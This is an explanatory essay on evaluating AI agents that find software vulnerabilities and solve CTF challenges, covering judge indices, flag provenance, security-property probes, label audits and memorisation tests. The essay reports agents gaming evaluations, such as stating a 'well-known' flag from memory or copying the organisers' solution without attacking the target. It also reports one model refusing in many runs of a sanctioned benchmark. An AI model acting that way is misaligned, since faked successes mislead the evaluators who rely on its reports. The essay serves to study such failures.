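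Suppose an agent recovers the flag by a route the expert never considered. The judge might give it 0.9 for accuracy, efficiency and adaptability but only 0.3 for the other three factors, because the agent studied and attacked a different weakness. Its index would be 0.60. A second agent follows the expert's approach closely, but its attack fails and it finds nothing. If it gets 0.4 for exploitation methodology and 0.9 for everything else, its index would be 0.82. These ratings are invented, and a good judge might recognise that the new route works. But the judge has only one solution for comparison, and most challenges presumably have more than one.

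In the published results, the index and the success rate sometimes rank models differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 of 50 challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 24, but Pro had the higher average index. Shao and colleagues suggest that Pro's reasoning was more structured and closer to a human's. That may be right, but Flash would also have a lower index if it had found more solutions of its own.

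Successful runs generally scored higher than failed ones, mainly on exploitation, efficiency and adaptability. The ratings for reconnaissance and vulnerability understanding, which make up a third of the index, hardly depended on whether the agent found anything.

An agent can also score well on the index by recalling a solution from memory. The challenges come from contests held between 2017 and 2023, and an agent that saw a published solution in training could reproduce the expert's steps very closely.

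### Where the flag came from

A trace can be more useful as evidence of where an answer came from. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 CTF challenges, in which the agents recovered 1,056 flags. Their system, CTF-ABACUS, doesn't use a reference solution. It works as follows:

1. It puts every tool call and result in order, including those of sub-agents.
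2. It labels each step with a technique and a stage of the attack, such as gathering information or exploiting a weakness.
3. It finds where the flag first appears, and whether it came from the target, an outside source or the agent's own reasoning.
4. It looks for an earlier step in which the agent really attacked the target.

A flag counts as a genuine solve if the target revealed it after such an attack, whatever route the agent took. The program reads the flag's first appearance directly from the trace, but a language model has to judge which step was the attack. People reviewed all 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's reasoning. The published percentages and counts give this breakdown:

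| Origin of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| the target, after an attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| the agent's reasoning, with a derivation that people verified | 115 | 10.9% |
| the target, without an attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| the model's memory | 9 | 0.9% |
| an outside source | 8 | 0.8% |
| a leak, a guess or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Milner and colleagues call the last four rows unsupported. In one unsupported run, an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was supposed to examine. It called the challenge "well-known" and stated the flag anyway. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target, so it copied the flag from the organisers' solution on GitHub. The solution described the right procedure, but the agent carried out none of it. Ordinary scoring counts both runs as successes.

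Most of the unsupported flags were in places where the agent could simply read them. The agent did find these flags by looking, but that isn't evidence of the skill the challenge was supposed to test.

Security researchers checked a sample of 92 flags that came from the target, without seeing the system's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of its verdicts of a genuine solve and 86.7% of its verdicts that a flag was obtained without an attack. These percentages fit 72 of 77 and 13 of 15, so the second is based on very few cases. If the researchers were right about every disagreement and the sample is typical, about 50 flags labelled as genuine solves should not be, and about 20 other flags should be. The share of genuine solves would fall only from 72.9% to about 70%.

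Counting only flags obtained by an attack lowered the models' scores by 17.4 to 22.6 points and changed their order considerably (the rank correlation was 0.60). This criterion seems too strict because it excludes the 115 flags that agents worked out by reasoning. All six models solved one reverse-engineering challenge this way. Solving a challenge by reasoning still counts as solving it, so 83.8% is a fairer figure for the share of flags with good support.

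Simpler methods could not replace the full reconstruction. A keyword rule applied to the command that produced the flag raised an alarm about as often for attack-backed flags (28.2%) as for unsupported ones (29.0%). The best single feature of a run had an AUROC of only 0.617. The same command can reflect careful analysis or a lucky glimpse of an exposed flag, depending on what came before it in the run.

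Provenance shows that an agent carried out an attack, but not where the idea came from. An agent that repeats an attack it remembers for a challenge would still get a genuine solve. The instructions can also supply the idea. *ProtoArena* (Miao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such help by giving agents different amounts of information about the same 80 network environments, with the goal and verifier unchanged. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 48.8% of the environments when the instructions explained the weakness and gave step-by-step guidance, and in 12.5% when they specified only the effect to achieve.

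A success gets the same outcome label in both conditions, but the agent had to find the weakness itself only in the second. Even then, it knew that a weakness existed and roughly what effect it would have, and someone searching real software knows neither of these things.

### Lists, crashes and security properties

An evaluator can check whether a finding is true by comparing it with a list of known vulnerabilities. *HoF-Bench* (2026) uses vulnerabilities that already have a CVE number, the public identifier for a disclosed flaw. AISLE, a company that sells AI-based vulnerability detection, discovered all of them, so the list may favour flaws that methods like AISLE's are good at finding. Every author had ties to the company.

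A correct description of a flaw is weaker evidence of discovery than a working attack. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests for each separately on 72 known vulnerabilities in AI-agent software. One test checks whether the path the agent describes matches the known one, without running the program. The full test requires a working attack, confirmed by a verifier outside the agent. The paper's system passed the full test 59.3% of the time, compared with 38.4% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or 46.3% for Codex with a matching token budget.

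Both of these benchmarks can only credit flaws that somebody had already found. Crash checks can confirm a new flaw because they run the program and detect whether it crashes or misuses memory. They can't confirm flaws that don't cause that kind of failure, such as one that lets a refund system pay strangers.

For their benchmark of 13 Android applications, Zhang and colleagues instead wrote down the security properties each application must guarantee and turned them into 495 automatic checks, called probes. One of the applications, Home Assistant, can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives home, so no other app on the phone should be able to change the phone's recorded location. The probe for this property compares the location stored on the server before and after an attack, so it detects a change however the attacker made it.

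Scoring has four steps:

1. The agent investigates a copy of the application and submits one attack. It plays either a malicious app on the victim's phone or a remote user with an ordinary account.
2. The evaluator replays the attack on a fresh copy with known data.
3. Hidden probes inspect the phone, the server and the databases. The run counts as triggered if any property no longer holds.
4. To identify the vulnerability, the evaluator replays the attack on versions with and without a particular patch. If the effect disappears with the patch, the attack used the vulnerability that the patch removes.

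Zhang and colleagues tested five agents in 500 runs, of which 124 triggered a probe. Without the source code, the best agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, triggered probes in 7 of the 13 applications when acting as a malicious app and in 2 of 12 when acting as a remote attacker. Providing the source code only slightly increased the share of agent, application and attacker role combinations in which at least one of two runs triggered a probe, from 28.8% to 32.8%.

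Every trigger came from a probe written for the specific application. Generic probes, which check for things like crashes and leaked secrets, were active in 80 of the 124 triggered runs and never fired. A benchmark with only generic checks would have given those 80 runs no credit.

Counting triggers overstates the number of discoveries because several runs can trigger the same vulnerability. Three vulnerabilities account for 57 of the 124 triggered runs. When the researchers attributed triggers to vulnerabilities, they found that the agents had reached 19 of the 24 distinct vulnerabilities that could be identified by patching. Nobody had publicly reported 23 of those 24 before the researchers and their agents found them while building and running the benchmark. Maintainers have confirmed 12 so far. A list compiled from public records beforehand would have contained one of the 24 and missed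 18 of the 19 that the agents reached.

Two results are also good evidence that the triggers were real. An attack that did nothing triggered no probe in any of the 25 combinations of application and attacker role. In 120 of the 124 triggered runs, the researchers found a patch that changed the result.

The absence of any triggered probe is much weaker evidence, and doesn't show that an application is secure. When the researchers replayed their own attacks on the 24 vulnerabilities, the attacks on 5 of them triggered none of the application-specific probes. For 4 of those 5, no probe or baseline covered the place where the effect occurred. The probes may miss a larger share of other vulnerabilities, because the same team found 23 of these 24 and used trial runs by agents to help choose the properties.

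Probes can also fail to trigger because of the agent. In 48 runs, the agent produced no attack that the evaluator could score. Claude Opus 5 refused at some point in 42.4% of its runs with a surviving transcript, and most of those runs triggered no probes.

### New findings that count as false alarms

A list of known vulnerabilities has no label for a flaw that nobody has reported yet, so a true new finding looks like a mistake. Let $K$ be the known vulnerabilities, $V$ all the real ones and $R$ those the agent reports. The evaluator wants the quantities on the left but can calculate only those on the right:

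$$\text{precision} = \frac{|R \cap V|}{|R|} \quad\text{measured as}\quad \frac{|R \cap K|}{|R|}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|R \cap V|}{|V|} \quad\text{measured as}\quad \frac{|R \cap K|}{|K|}$$

Suppose an application has ten known vulnerabilities, and two agents each submit 12 reports:

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| known vulnerabilities reported | 6 | 6 |
| new and real | 4 | 0 |
| wrong | 2 | 6 |
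| measured precision | 50% | 50% |
| true precision | 83% | 50% |
| measured recall | 60% | 60% |

Agents X and Y have identical measured scores, although X discovered four new flaws and Y sent the maintainers six false alarms. Neither agent's true recall can be calculated, because the total number of real flaws is unknown. There are at least 14, so agent X found at most 71% of them, but if there are 40, it found only 25%.

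In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which an agent based on GPT-5.4 tested Gitea, an application for hosting code, and reported four genuine defects. The run counted as a failure because none of them was the target vulnerability. The researchers acknowledge that their success rates therefore measure discovery of one specified flaw per task, not of any security defect.

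*A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) calls unmatched reports "ground-truth-relative false positives" and notes that they aren't necessarily wrong. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) reports only the share of known vulnerabilities that an agent finds. It suggests measuring precision separately, for example by labelling findings on code that has no known vulnerabilities. This would work only if the labellers investigated each finding, since such code may still have unknown vulnerabilities.

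A better solution is to keep updating the list. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), which evaluates agents that test systems by attacking them, recommends that experts periodically review new kinds of unmatched finding and add the real ones to the list. A program would then rescore every agent. This would correct precision for the reviewed findings, but recall would still be relative to what has been found so far.

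Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples. An evaluator who applies the same method to vulnerabilities can underestimate the total. In MobileCyBench, agents found 12 vulnerabilities without source code and 17 with it, including 10 that they found both ways. If the two searches were independent, the total would be about 12 × 17 / 10, or 20, but the researchers already knew of 24. One reason is that agents tend to find the same flaws, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

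### Checking labels by running the code

The labels for known vulnerabilities can be wrong too. Datasets for training and testing vulnerability detectors often label a function as vulnerable because a security fix changed it, but a fix may also change harmless code. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) audited all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in three widely used datasets of C and C++ code. An agent based on Claude Opus 5 rebuilt the program as it was before and after each fix, tried to trigger the defect, and checked whether the labelled function was responsible.

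| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| confirmed as vulnerable | 40.5% | 92.2% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| label corrected | 43.4% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 19.0% |
| attacked, but undecided | 13.6% | 6.2% | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| not successfully measured | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

In one example, a fix to the compression library zstd changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four as vulnerable. The fix added a missing size check to one of them and only logging code to the other three. Zhang and Chen confirmed the first label and corrected the other three.

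A failed attempt to trigger a defect was not enough for a correction, because the agent might have tried the wrong inputs or stopped too early. Zhang and Chen required seven checks, $C_1$ to $C_7$, and a reason $R$, based on the source code, why the function was not at fault:

$$N_{\text{corr}} = \left(\bigwedge_{j=1}^{7} C_j\right) \wedge R$$

The checks included whether the test executed the disputed code and whether the oracle could have detected the suspected defect. If any condition was not met, the function stayed undecided.

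Zhang and Chen reviewed 581 of the decisions without seeing the agent's verdicts. Depending on the dataset, they supported 90% to 92% of the confirmations and 93% to 99% of the corrections. Agreement with labels from two earlier studies was only moderate (kappa 0.36 to 0.55), but the two studies' agreement with each other was also only 0.55.

Some of this disagreement is about what the label means. Zhang and Chen confirm a label if the function has any real defect, even one unrelated to the reported vulnerability. In 17 of the 21 disagreements with one of the studies on BigVul, the agent confirmed a function that the study had judged secure. A confirmed function can therefore have a real defect without having caused the reported vulnerability.

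Existing detectors scored much worse after the labels were corrected. On BigVul, the LineVul detector's precision fell from 0.91 to 0.47 with the same model and threshold. F1 fell for all five detectors tested on both BigVul and DiverseVul. Removing undecided functions also changed the test sets, so wrong labels may not explain the whole drop. But a detector that had only learned which functions security fixes tend to touch would have scored well on the old labels.

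The audit cost about $60,000 and covered only functions already labelled vulnerable. The corrected collection has 15,890 vulnerable functions and 521,701 labelled non-vulnerable, most of which nobody attacked. If just 1% of the functions labelled non-vulnerable contain an undiscovered flaw, more than 5,000 are mislabelled, and if a detector found one, its finding would be counted as a false alarm.

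### Separating discovery from memory

Even with perfect labels, an agent may find a flaw because it has already read about it. Yang and colleagues tested for this with AnonVul, a benchmark of 132 real vulnerabilities in disguised software. Each vulnerability lets someone break an application's rules about who may do what, for example by sending a refund to the wrong customer. The researchers removed product names, versions and other recognisable details but kept the roles, permissions and workflows. They then replayed a known attack to confirm that it still worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the patched one.

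The best of six agents, Claude Opus 4.8, found the target vulnerability in 23.11% of its attempts. Together, the six agents found 63 of the 132 target vulnerabilities.

For 20 of the vulnerabilities, Yang and colleagues restored the names and versions without revealing the flaw. Successes rose from 51 of 240 attempts (21.25%) to 98 of 240 (40.83%). On the file-sharing application Copyparty, they rose from 2 of 12 attempts to all 12.

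This is strong evidence that agents benefit from recognising software, but the extra successes weren't all due to memorised vulnerabilities. In the attempts with names restored, 31.3% showed prior knowledge of the software and 24.2% mentioned known or suspected vulnerabilities in it. An agent might also know how a product's interface normally works, which is legitimate expertise that a human auditor would use too. The written record doesn't establish how much came from memory, because an agent can use what it remembers without mentioning it.

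Recognition can also mislead. With Gitea's name restored, an agent based on Kimi K2.6 pursued unrelated old vulnerabilities and never tested the right rule.

A disguised test probably understates how useful an agent would be to a maintainer, because an agent working on real software would usually know its name. Disguising the software does give better evidence of what the agent can find without having read the answer, although Yang and colleagues note that some identifying signals may remain.

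Another partial safeguard is to use flaws that became public only after the model was trained. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) cautions that a flaw with no public solution may still have been in the training data.

In MobileCyBench, the agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol successfully attacked an old version of the file-sharing software ownCloud. The vulnerability was real, but the agent didn't discover it. It had been public since November 2023, more than two years before the model's training cutoff, and the agent also read the public advisory during the run.

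An agent based on GPT-5.5 found the weakness in Home Assistant's location reporting. The attack triggered the probes, and its effect disappeared when the researchers patched the flaw, so the finding was correct. The agent had the application's source code and looked up more of it online, but it consulted no security advisories. Nobody had publicly reported the flaw, which now has a CVE number and a fix. Somebody could have reported it privately to the maintainers first, but the agent is unlikely to have seen such a report.
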